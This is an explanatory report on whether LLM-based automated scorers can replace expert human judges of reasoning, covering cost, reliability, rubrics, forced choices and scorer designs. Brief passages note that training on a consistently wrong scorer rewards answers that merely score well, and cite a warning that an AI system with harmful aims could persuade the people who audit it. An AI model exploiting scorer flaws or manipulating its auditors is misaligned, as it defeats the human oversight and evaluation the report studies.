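# Can automated scorers replace human judges of AI-assisted reasoning?

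## Why human judging of AI-assisted reasoning is hard to scale

AI-assisted reasoning is reasoning that a person does with an AI system and records as an argument, a report, a proof or a justified decision. Examples include a policy analyst drafting a memo with a chatbot and a student team working out a research proposal with a language model. In some fields, a mechanical check is enough to judge the result. A test suite shows whether code works, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof. Most arguments about policy, law, ethics or research strategy have no such check, so they need a human judge who knows the subject well enough to follow the argument and say whether it holds.

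An automated scorer is a program that rates reasoning without a person. It is usually a large language model (LLM) that is given the text and a rubric, a written set of criteria and instructions for marking. Researchers also call it an "LLM judge" or "autograder". It is fast and cheap, but it is an open question whether its scores measure the same thing as an expert's.

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) explain why the question of replacing human judges matters most where nobody can look up the answer. They hope that AI systems will help people understand and reduce the risks of AI, but much of that work has no experiment or proof to settle it and rests on argument alone, which they call conceptual reasoning. Its conclusions stay in dispute for decades, but the research organisation Epoch AI notes in describing their work that people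 can still judge the quality of the individual arguments.

Judges of an argument must separate its reasoning quality from its presentation and persuasiveness, though the three usually go together. Reasoning quality is how well the stated evidence and steps support the conclusion. Presentation is everything a writer could change without changing the reasoning, such as fluency, length, confidence and layout. Persuasiveness is how far the text moves a reader towards its conclusion, whether or not its reasons are good. Language models write fluently by default, so polish is weaker evidence than it once was of the thought behind a text.

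A scorer must also be both reliable and valid, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a teacher marks essays by counting the words. The marks are highly reliable, meaning that the same work gets the same score from different judges or on different occasions. They have almost no validity, because they do not measure what the teacher says they measure. Running a program twice is enough to test its reliability, but testing its validity requires an independent view of which essays are good. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small models whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a clinical setting in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their five automated judges were very consistent from run to run, but the best of them matched clinicians on only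 four of eleven criteria.

### Two critiques of one argument

One case in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows what an expert judge does that a quick reader does not. The dataset contains short position texts and critiques of them, which specialists rated.

The position concerns the is/ought gap, the idea usually credited to David Hume that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from premises that only describe how things are. The text claims to bridge the gap in three lines, which amount to this:

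1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is logically valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The first premise is about what someone believes, and the second is that her beliefs are true. Both premises seem purely descriptive, yet together they entail a moral duty.

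Two of the critiques in the dataset open by granting that the argument is valid but denying that it gets from "is" to "ought". One objects that Premise 1 already contains an "ought". The other objects to Premise 2. Its reason is that the argument works only if Premise 2 means, among other things, that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it, which is a moral claim.

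Both are clear and confident, and both attack the core of the position, but only the second is right. Premise 1 contains the word "ought" only inside a report of a belief, so it can be true even if Bertie has no duties, just as "Aunt Dahlia believes that whales are fish" can be true whatever whales are. Someone who thinks that nobody ever ought to do anything can accept Premise 1, but must then reject Premise 2, which contains the moral content.

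Three of the dataset's authors rated both critiques from 0 to 1 on centrality, strength and dead weight. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims the critique attacks, strength is how far the critique refutes those claims, and dead weight is the share of its content that adds nothing. The table shows their ratings alongside those that Claude Opus 4, a language model Anthropic released in 2025, gave the failed critique.

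| Dimension | Critique of Premise 1: experts | Critique of Premise 1: Claude Opus 4 | Critique of Premise 2: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
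| Single issue | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The experts gave the two critiques nearly the same scores for clarity, focus and economy, and where the scores differed, one expert rated the better critique slightly lower. The critiques differed in strength and correctness, which a judge can score only by working through the argument. Claude Opus 4 matched the experts on every dimension that can be judged from a careful skim, but its scores for strength and correctness were far from theirs. Its written reasoning included the decisive fact that Premise 1 describes a belief, yet it still concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and rated the critique as excellent.

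Cooper and colleagues chose this example because it was one of the model's largest mistakes, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. They call it fairly typical in kind, in that the model reached a wrong conclusion with very little thought. Newer models have since done better on the dataset, but in August 2026 the best of them still fell well short of the agreement that the researchers think possible.

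The rubric behind these marks limits how much presentation can count. A critique gets the same mark for strength whether it says a claim is wrong or only that it may be wrong, provided the reasons are the same. Style still affects the overall mark somewhat. Insight and good writing might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to 0.6, and a perfect refutation buried in waffle might earn only 0.5. The researchers also warn that a scorer could do well on their dataset just by recognising who wrote each critique, because the long critiques they wrote themselves, in a recognisable style, are almost always strong, while the model-written ones are disproportionately weak.

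### What expert judging costs

Rating one short critique like those above takes an expert about 5 to 15 minutes. At that pace, the 2,140 ratings in the August 2026 version of the dataset would take between 180 and 535 hours, and longer texts take longer. Discussing disagreements adds more time. For a set of roughly 50 arguments, four to six people first gave independent ratings and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. Even if only four of them took part in the discussions, that was more than half an hour of expert time per argument. There are also few people to do the work. A single researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments.

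The clearest cost figures come from a study in Rwanda, where local clinicians and language models answered community health workers' questions about patients. Williams and colleagues had six other clinicians judge a sample of the answers, which cost about $9.17 per response. The most expensive automated judge cost about 12 cents per response, one seventy-fifth as much. A clinician or a model wrote each answer alone, so this was not strictly joint work, but the judge's task is much the same.

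A companion paper, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), reports the cost of producing the answers. A general practitioner's answer cost $5.43, a nurse's $3.80 and a language model's about a third of a cent. Judging an answer therefore cost more than paying a doctor to write one, and around 2,600 times as much as generating one with a model. Human judging is hard to scale mainly because AI has made reasoning much cheaper to produce without lowering the price of experts' time.

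Rutunda and colleagues then work out what checking would cost in a national service. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, and clinicians judged the answers for a tenth of the study's fee, the bill would still exceed $13 million a year. An automated judge would cost a little under $2 million for the same number of answers, at 12 cents each. Clinicians would therefore cost between seven and eight times as much as the automated judge, compared with seventy-five times as much at the study's full fee. Research fees are a poor guide to what a health service would pay, and a service could also check only a sample of answers. But checking would have to continue for as long as the service used the model, because a model can answer a question safely today and answer the same question unsafely next month.

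### Three uses of a score

How good an automated scorer has to be depends on what people do with its scores.

One use of scoring is to measure whether AI assistance helps. Researchers compare work done with AI against work done without it, and the difference in average quality is the uplift. Random errors largely cancel in an average, and a scorer that gives everyone 0.3 points too much leaves the difference between the groups unchanged. But differential error, meaning error that is larger for one group than for the other, biases the uplift estimate. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) collected 70 one-page research proposals from student teams, some working with AI and some only with each other. On a five-point scale, the human reviewers gave the two groups the same average, while the model GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.13 points higher. With so few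 proposals, the mismatch between model and humans could still be chance (p = 0.059), but an uplift study that relied on GPT-4.1 alone would have reported a benefit that the reviewers did not see. The mismatch appeared even though GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the panel's average than a typical individual reviewer's were.

An editor or funder with more submissions than reviewers may want a program only for screening, to pick out the pieces that deserve an expert's time. Uniform leniency does no harm here, because the editor can move the cut-off, and neither does a large error that leaves a piece on the correct side of it. The scorer does have to order the pieces near the cut-off correctly. The worst mistake is to reject a strong piece, since nobody will look at it again, whereas an expert can still catch a weak piece that gets through. Scores that are close on average do not guarantee a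 good order. In the same study, GPT-4.1 picked the panel's favourite proposal for 55% of the research questions, against 70% for individual reviewers, though the reviewers had an advantage because their own rankings went into the panel's average. Williams and colleagues think that a panel of automated judges might be justifiable for rough screening, such as weeding out grossly unsuitable medical models.

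Scoring errors matter most when the scores are used to train a model. A developer has the model produce many answers, has a scorer rate them, and adjusts the model so that highly rated kinds of answer become more common. Random errors average out over enough examples, but training reinforces consistent ones because it favours whatever scores well, deservedly or not. If a scorer reliably gives 0.9 to critiques that spot the word "ought" in the wrong premise, the model will learn to write more of them, even though the same mistake would barely move an average in an uplift study. Training also needs more scores than any other use, and no team of experts could rate arguments in such quantities. Cooper and colleagues point out that current methods depend on abundant data and reliable feedback, and that models tend to be weaker at tasks where nobody can verify the result.

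### Can a scorer take the expert's place?

Published answers fall into three camps. The first holds that automated scorers can replace human judges, at least for some purposes. *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of language models on German tax law, calls its automated evaluator a "scalable alternative to manual grading" for comparing models. The case rests partly on human grading being an imperfect standard. The graders disagreed substantially about individual statements, while the automated scores closely followed the graders' average.

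Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*. They had language models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes. An automated judge's marks often differed from those of the official examining committee. They conclude that current models cannot yet replace human judges or independent examiners in this field, and they apply a strict standard, arguing that being correct on average is not enough in law. They tested models from 2025 and leave open whether better ones could replace human judges.

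The third answer is to share the work. Chen and colleagues conclude that today's automated judges are better suited to being "evaluation assistants" than general replacements. In the most developed version, a program scores everything and experts judge a random subset, called a human audit sample, to estimate the program's errors and correct for them. Some researchers already divide the work along these lines. For *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), GPT-5.5 rated all 784 theories, and two professors rated random subsets of 160 and 80 so that the researchers could compare its ratings with theirs.

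## How human experts judge reasoning, and how reliable they are

Researchers test an automated scorer by comparing its scores with reference ratings, which are experts' judgements of the same work. The test can be no more reliable than those ratings. No scorer can match two experts who give the same essay different marks. If both experts make the same mistake, a scorer that avoids it will appear to be wrong.

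### Rubrics and forced choices

Researchers collect expert judgements in two main ways. One is to mark each piece separately against a rubric, as Cooper and colleagues did with the critiques of the is/ought argument. The other is forced choice, in which a rater reads two answers to the same question and must pick the better-reasoned one.

A rubric scores each piece separately, so a reader can tell whether it is good or only better than its rival, and the scores on each criterion show where it fell short. But using a rubric takes time, and raters disagree because they interpret words such as "central" or "good" differently. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, argue that forced choices are quicker and less demanding, though raters have to combine every quality of a text into one decision. A forced choice between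 the two is/ought critiques would show that the attack on Premise 2 won, but not that the attack on Premise 1 failed completely.

Forced choices also require far more judgements. Comparing each of *n* pieces with every other takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 pieces and 499,500 for 1,000. Marcoci and colleagues tried to reduce this number by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A sorting procedure called an AVL tree uses this assumption to place each new piece after comparing it with only a few others. Ranking 1,000 pieces would then take about 30,000 judgements, even with three raters on every comparison. With three novices per comparison, the rankings correlated 0.91, on average, with those from all possible comparisons. The correlation was 0.58 with one novice per comparison and 0.47 with one expert, so the shortcut is reliable only when several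 people judge each pair.

### The intelligence agencies' rubric

US intelligence agencies had to judge reasoning long before chatbots could write reports. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for those agencies, describes a notorious failure in *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023). Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nearly all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one source, codenamed "Curveball", who had made it up. Analysts discounted or ignored the evidence against his story.

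After this failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress demanded common standards for analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets out these standards, which include describing sources properly, expressing uncertainty, considering alternatives and arguing clearly and logically. Officials turned them into a detailed rubric, with most criteria rated from "poor" to "excellent".

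IARPA later funded a programme called CREATE, which developed tools to help groups of analysts write better-reasoned reports. Researchers on one of its projects, SWARM, tested whether people could apply the ICD 203 rubric consistently. Fifteen raters with experience of marking essays used a lightly adapted version to mark 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems. They first trained for two hours and practised on sample reports until they seemed to share an understanding of the criteria.

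The reliability of one rater's total mark was still poor, at 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging three raters' marks raised it to 0.61, and averaging all fifteen raised it to 0.90. Dropping the criterion on the use of charts and other visual material raised the three-rater figure to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters would have. A badly chosen criterion can therefore waste much of the effort of collecting more ratings.

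Averaging cancels out the quirks of individual raters but not flaws they share, such as a flaw in the rubric they all use, so 15 raters can agree closely and still be rewarding tidy layout. Some raters complained that they had to give credit for the mere presence of a feature, such as headings that separated facts from assumptions, even when the underlying work was weak. One described a report that scored highly for its clear message but did not address the question. When the researchers asked how well the rubric helped to separate reasoning from writing, eight of the 14 who answered called it fairly useful, four somewhat useful and two only slightly useful.

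### Forced choices on problems with known answers

To check validity, Marcoci and colleagues needed a sign of quality that did not depend on the raters, so they used problems with known answers. The 17 problems included logic questions, visual puzzles, photographs to locate and a jar of sweets to count. Eighteen teams of five to 21 people had 48 hours to submit answers, each with a written rationale. The teams produced 279 rationales, averaging 162 words.

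Raters saw a problem and two teams' rationales, and chose the team that had justified its answer better. The researchers checked how often the chosen rationale supported the more accurate answer, leaving out pairs whose answers were equally accurate. The novice raters were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The expert raters had postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning and had marked students' logic coursework.

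| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of raters | 218 | 6 |
| Problems judged | 17 | 9 |
| Chose the rationale with the more accurate answer | 62.2% | 74.4% |
| Same measure, on rationales that both groups judged | 66% | 76% |
| Agreement between raters on the same pair | 70.6% | 81.0% |
| Sets of three rationales ranked consistently | 73.9% | 90.4% |
| Median time per choice | 9 seconds | 14 seconds |

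Both groups did better than chance, which would give 50% on both accuracy and agreement. The 12-point gap between them slightly overstates the value of expertise, because the experts judged only the nine problems closest to their field. The gap was 10 points on the rationales that both groups judged. The novices' consistency is less impressive than it looks, because tossing a coin for every comparison would rank 75% of the sets of three consistently, if each set counts once.

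Accuracy also varied widely between problems. The experts chose the more accurate answer 96% of the time on one critical-reasoning question but only 44% of the time on a probability question, where novices did so 52% of the time. The probability question described a "mystery person" who has no flying licence and comes from one of two groups of 100 people. In Group A, 20% of people hold a licence, and in Group B, 60% do. The task was to work out how likely it is that the person belongs to Group A.

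Eighty people in Group A and 40 in Group B have no licence, so the chance that a person without a licence is from Group A is 80 out of 120, or 67%. One team gave that argument in a few lines. Another wrote a longer, more formal rationale that defined its terms, applied Bayes' theorem (the standard rule for updating probabilities) and arrived at 25%. The arithmetic was right, but it gave the chance for a person who *has* a licence. A rater who looks for the right formula and orderly steps could easily approve this rationale, and only someone who works through the problem will see the mistake. Only 7% of the answers to this problem were correct, so the raters had few good rationales to find.

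Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of reasoning quality. A team can guess correctly and justify its guess badly, or reason well and make a mistake at the last step. The raters could also see the answers, so anyone able to solve the problem could choose the rationale that reached the right one. That may help explain why novices scored 98% on one visual puzzle. Judges of a policy argument cannot rely on a correct answer in this way, so these results probably overstate how well people judge reasoning on open questions.

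### A scorer that counted words

Marcoci and colleagues later built a simple automated scorer from the same data. They calculated 121 measures of the language in each of the 148 rationales that both groups had judged, such as length, use of pronouns and emotional words, and signs of weighing different perspectives. They then fitted a regression, a formula that combines only the useful measures, to predict how often raters would prefer each rationale.

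The regression worked well on new rationales for problems in its training data. Its predictions correlated above 0.5 with the raters' preferences. They also tracked answer accuracy better than length alone, which had a correlation of 0.27 with accuracy, compared with 0.41 for the experts' own choices. When the researchers tested the regression on problems left out of training, it had difficulty matching even word count as a predictor of accuracy. The version trained directly on accuracy transferred worst, probably because it relied on features of particular problems, such as words about money.

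The researchers take the regression's success on familiar problems as a sign that it tracked a real dimension of reasoning quality. That may be true statistically, because its most useful measure counted words of comparison and precedent, such as "than", "average" and "past", which people who compare cases carefully tend to use. But the measure also correlated 0.72 with length, and the regression could not follow an argument. Inserting "not" at the crucial step would ruin a rationale and barely change its word counts. A scorer can therefore agree well with human judges on familiar questions by detecting writing habits that usually go with good reasoning.

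### From marking reports to commenting on drafts

In 2021 IARPA asked researchers how to measure the quality of reasoning in reports on real, complex issues, including some where nobody may ever learn the truth. It was less interested in artificial problems that supply all the necessary information, as most of the SWARM problems do. It asked how closely expert judges agreed, how long they took to train and how long they needed for each report. It also asked how each method would "distinguish quality of reasoning from quality of writing".

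Its next programme, REASON, announced in 2023, aimed to improve reports while analysts were still writing them. On request, software would point out relevant evidence that the analyst had missed and strengths and weaknesses in the draft's reasoning. In DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*, the programme's manager, Steven Rieber, compared this to a grammar checker. He thought it a harder problem because real-life reasoning has no formal rules for evidence and logic like those for grammar and spelling. But the software could be useful without being close to perfect because analysts would discard its bad suggestions, a check that an automated scorer working alone would lack.

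IARPA planned to fund the work for 42 months, in two phases, and to have an independent team evaluate the systems. According to IARPA's *REASON*, the programme's public description, the team was to determine whether the software helped analysts find valuable evidence, identify strengths and weaknesses in reasoning, and produce better reports. The description gives no results and does not explain how the team would judge whether one report was better than another. Evaluating the software would require the kind of measure that IARPA had asked researchers for in 2021.

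### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

The LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) dataset, which supplied the is/ought critiques, has no known answers to check against, so Cooper and colleagues rated arguments instead of conclusions. One of their examples concerns utilitarianism, roughly the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. A critic might object that the theory fails if the amount of good is infinite. People can see that this objection hardly matters if the theory's defender was talking only about finite cases, whether or not they accept utilitarianism.

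The researchers admit that they cannot easily justify this approach in theory, so they appeal to experience. Few great philosophical debates have ended, yet opponents often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments rather than answers. The researchers add that an argument is easier to judge alongside the claims and objections it responds to, and sometimes easier to judge on one dimension at a time.

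Their rubric has seven dimensions. Besides centrality, strength and dead weight, raters score correctness (the share of the critique that is true), clarity (whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning), focus on a single issue, and overall quality. Scoring these separately prevents raters from mistaking one merit for another. A critique that makes only true but irrelevant points can get full marks for correctness without weakening the position. One with nine bad arguments and one decisive refutation loses marks for correctness but still gets credit for the refutation.

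Raters using the rubric were not shown who or what had written a critique, except in some early ratings, but they could often tell when it was a language model. When two raters differed widely, they discussed the case, and either could add a revised rating if the other had noticed something they had missed. The original rating stayed on record.

Emery Cooper, the main rater, also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the best language-model raters. Such checks will catch some of her mistakes but are unlikely to catch those she shares with the models. The rechecking could therefore make the models look slightly better than they are.

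#### How far the experts agreed

The best evidence of agreement comes from roughly 50 critiques that several people rated separately and then discussed. The researchers told raters to change a rating only because of the argument, never because they were outnumbered. The researchers measured disagreement from 0 to 1, as a weighted average of the gaps between two sets of marks, with half the weight on the overall mark. Raters differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. Any long discussion would produce some of that improvement, since people who have talked a case through are no longer independent judges.

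Cooper's initial ratings were 0.12 from the final average. After she rechecked them, before any discussion, the gap was 0.08. She had the models' ratings available when she rechecked, but found that they added little to looking again. Much of the error in one expert's ratings may therefore come from haste or oversight.

When raters disagreed widely, discussion usually brought every pair to within 0.3 of each other. In one case, they came to agree closely on the strength of a critique while holding opposite views about its conclusion. We would expect this if arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, but it is a single case among specialists who work closely together.

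Three large disagreements remained. In one, the position was that poverty does not make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compared someone born without legs to someone whose government had removed their legs at birth, and argued that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Four raters gave this critique overall marks of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The critique depends on an intuition, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that people's intuitions often match the conclusions they already hold, so a rater's view of the conclusion can affect the mark on such arguments.

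Differences in how raters interpreted a text caused more trouble than differences in intuition. Vague critiques were especially hard to rate, above all those by language models. These sometimes seemed to make a good point by accident, but then showed that the model had not understood it, and raters had to decide how much credit to give for the point they could see in the text. Strength was also hard to rate in the middle of the scale, between about 0.2 and 0.8, where two experts could differ by almost 0.3 without either having a concrete reason. In the 2025 version of the dataset, many positions had only one critique, or only bad ones, which made it hard to test whether a scorer could rank critiques of the same position correctly.

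#### The agreement ceiling

Epoch AI reports a model's LMCA score as the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the experts' disagreements that even an ideal judge would reach only about 0.85, which is the agreement ceiling. A correlation of 0.85 accounts for about 72% of the variation in the experts' ratings (0.85 squared), so on this estimate the remaining 28% is noise that no scorer could predict.

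The ceiling accounts for differences between experts but not for errors they share, and it is based largely on one small set of critiques. The dataset has fewer than 1.5 ratings per argument, so for more than half of the arguments the experts' "average" is one person's rating, nearly always Cooper's. A scorer that had learned her habits could therefore come closer to the ceiling than one that avoided her mistakes.

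### How easily people are persuaded

Human judges might also be swayed by the texts they are judging. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much conversations changed people's views. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Some of the human persuaders were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to research them.

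The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In a later experiment, AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

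Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they gave. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them.

More information can be a good reason to change one's mind, so these results do not mean that the participants were fooled. But the participants only had to say whether they agreed with the proposal, which they could do without checking that the evidence supported it. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among more knowledgeable participants (5.4 points) than among less knowledgeable ones (7.0 points). An expert marking a finished text against a rubric has more time and a different task, and may resist persuasion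 better, but the experiments did not test this. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with harmful aims could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

### What human ratings can be a standard for

Expert ratings are a reasonable standard for comparing how well answers to the same question are argued, if several experts judge independently and have the time and knowledge to work through each argument. A single expert's marks can still be used to measure an automated scorer's average performance over many answers. But when that expert disagrees with the scorer about a particular answer, the disagreement is only weak evidence that the scorer is wrong, especially in the middle of the scale.

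Expert judgements cannot establish that a conclusion is true, and they lose their authority when the experts cannot follow the reasoning. On the flying-licence problem, a scorer that agreed perfectly with the experts would have picked the less accurate answer more often than not. Untrained readers' preferences are an even weaker standard, and a change in readers' opinions measures persuasiveness. The distinction between good reasoning and persuasive text matters because developers often train models on human approval, which can reward either.

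## How an automated scorer produces a score

An automated scorer starts with the task, the text and a rubric, as a human marker would. It may also get a reference answer, which it needs if it could not solve the task itself. A program puts these into one prompt, a language model generates a reply, and the program extracts the score from the reply.

Some errors arise before the model has judged anything. The Prometheus scorers that Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* could handle only 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, so the researchers needed a different model for records of tens of thousands of tokens. The reply may also contain no usable score. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, this happened in fewer than one in a thousand judgements, and the program substituted random answers.

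### Rating one text at a time

The simplest design asks the model to mark one text, say from 1 to 5. Before the model writes the mark, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The program can take the most probable mark, or it can use the probabilities to calculate an expected score:

E = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Here p(3) is the probability that the model writes "3", and the five probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the probabilities for one essay are 0.5 for a mark of 3, 0.4 for a 4 and 0.1 for a 5. The expected score is 1.5 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 3.6. For another essay, they are 0.5 for a 3, 0.4 for a 2 and 0.1 for a 1, so the expected score is 2.4. The most probable mark is 3 in both cases, so a program that recorded only that mark would give both essays the same score.

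These probabilities measure how likely the model is to write each mark, which is different from how likely the mark is to be right. A model can be almost certain to write "5" about a bad argument. If the developer does not reveal the probabilities, averaging the marks from repeated runs estimates the expected score.

The scorer receives only one text, so it has to turn words such as "adequate" into a number without other texts for comparison. It may rank essays correctly but score them all too high. Cooper and colleagues warn that some measures of a model's performance on their dataset depend heavily on how it uses the scale, so its scores may need adjusting before anyone compares them with the experts'.

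### Comparing two texts

A pairwise scorer sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one, as the human raters did in Marcoci and colleagues' forced-choice study. To turn many such choices into a scale, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text a positive strength *s*. The probability that text A beats text B is then:

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose A beats B in 75% of comparisons and B beats C in two thirds of them. Strengths of 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results, since 6/(6+2) is 75% and 2/(2+1) is two thirds. They predict that A will beat C in 6/(6+1) of comparisons, or about 86%. If C often beats A, no set of strengths will fit well, which suggests that the scorer is applying different standards to different pairs.

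Only the ratios between strengths matter, so 60, 20 and 10 would fit equally well. Like a single forced choice, the scale therefore cannot show whether any of the texts is good. If A wins every comparison, the data put no upper limit on its strength.

Pairwise scorers can also favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) randomised the order of each pair, which stops this preference from consistently helping one side. Randomising the order does not correct a preference for longer texts, because a text's length is the same in either position. The Bradley-Terry model would turn that preference into higher strengths for longer texts.

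### Checking items and steps

A checklist scorer checks separately for each thing an answer should contain and adds up the results. This works best when the items are specific facts. A checklist can miss a fault in how the items relate to each other, such as true premises that do not support the conclusion. It can also count one fault twice. Cooper and colleagues found that raters could record the same weakness in a critique as low strength or low centrality, so they advise using the product of the two scores instead of either one alone.

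A step-by-step scorer divides a chain of reasoning into steps and checks whether each follows from what came before. This can show where a mistake is, which an overall mark cannot, but the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps. If a scorer wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, independently of one another, it will find a fault in about 40% of sound ten-step arguments, because the chance that all ten steps pass is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). It can also pass an argument that correctly answers the wrong question, like the 25% in the flying-licence problem, unless it compares the argument with the task.

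### One rubric or many criteria?

Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, compared five grading designs. The simplest put the whole rubric in one prompt and asked for one mark. The second had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first. The third, the item-list design, asked a yes-or-no question about each required item. The fourth, decomposition, had a model break the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria. The fifth used a tool called DSPy to revise the prompt repeatedly until it gave smaller errors on practice texts.

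The researchers tried these designs with five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on four sets of expert-graded work: 235 school essays, 48 answers to specialist biology questions, 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and 596 replies to harmful requests. The table shows the average distance between the scorer's mark and the experts', so lower is better. The distances are rescaled to make the four sets comparable and averaged over the five models.

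| Design | Essays | Biology answers | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall rubric | 0.129 | 0.168 | 0.058 | 0.119 |
| Item list | not tested | 0.146 | 0.092 | not tested |
| Decomposition | 0.156 | not tested | not tested | 0.257 |
| Rewritten rubric | 0.135 | 0.182 | 0.117 | 0.454 |
| Optimised prompt | 0.258 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.205 |

The single rubric was the cheapest design and had the lowest average error on three of the four sets. Its advantage over decomposition depended on the model. On the essays, decomposition raised GPT-4o's error from 0.119 to 0.155 but barely changed GPT-4.1's, which was 0.134 with one rubric and 0.136 with decomposition.

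The biology answers were the exception. Item lists cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155 but slightly increased the errors of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to apply many criteria at once. With only 48 answers, however, most of these differences could be due to chance.

According to RAND's summary, the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. That reduction is relative to weaker models that also used a single rubric, so it came from choosing a better model and does not measure the single rubric's advantage over the other designs.

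The study is also a limited test of structured scoring. Dev and colleagues tuned the decomposed criteria and the optimised prompts on artificial practice texts. One model wrote each text to deserve a particular mark, another model marked it, and the researchers kept the text only if that mark matched the intended one. They suspect that the scorers fitted these texts too closely, and criteria tuned on real expert marks might do better. The essay experts had also given a single overall mark, which is what the single-rubric prompt asked for. The researchers left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

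### Scoring the structure of an argument

An overall mark does not show which part of an argument lost points, so there is a case for scoring with more structure. *Toulmin-based Reasoning Assessment through Constructive Elements for LLM CoT Evaluation* (2026) presents TRACE, a scorer for the reasoning that language models write out before answering. TRACE draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which data support a claim and a warrant explains why they do.

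A small language model first labels each sentence with any of eight elements, including claim, data, warrant, qualifier (a hedge) and monitoring (a comment on the writer's own progress). Fixed rules then produce two scores between 0 and 1. State validity, *V*, measures how closely the labels on each sentence match a list of approved combinations. Transition coherence, *C*, depends on how each sentence leads to the next. A move from data to a claim counts as good, a move from monitoring to a qualifier counts as bad, and many others are neutral:

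C = ½ × ((good − bad) / all transitions + 1)

TRACE = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C

If six of ten transitions are good, one is bad and three are neutral, then C is ½ × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75. With a state validity of 0.8, the TRACE score is 0.56 + 0.225, or about 0.79. Anyone can trace a low score back to particular sentences, but the labels come from a model whose workings are much harder to inspect.

The developers tested TRACE on 26,320 pieces of reasoning by seven models on 39 benchmarks. For each model on each benchmark, they compared the average TRACE score with the share of correct answers, and the two correlated at 0.74. The length of the reasoning correlated with accuracy at only −0.15. But the developers had chosen the good and bad transitions by trying every possible set and keeping the one that correlated best with accuracy, so the correlation would probably be lower on new material. The 0.74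 is also a correlation between averages, and the score is weak evidence of whether a single answer is correct. Correct answers scored only 0.04 to 0.07 higher than incorrect ones, depending on the subject.

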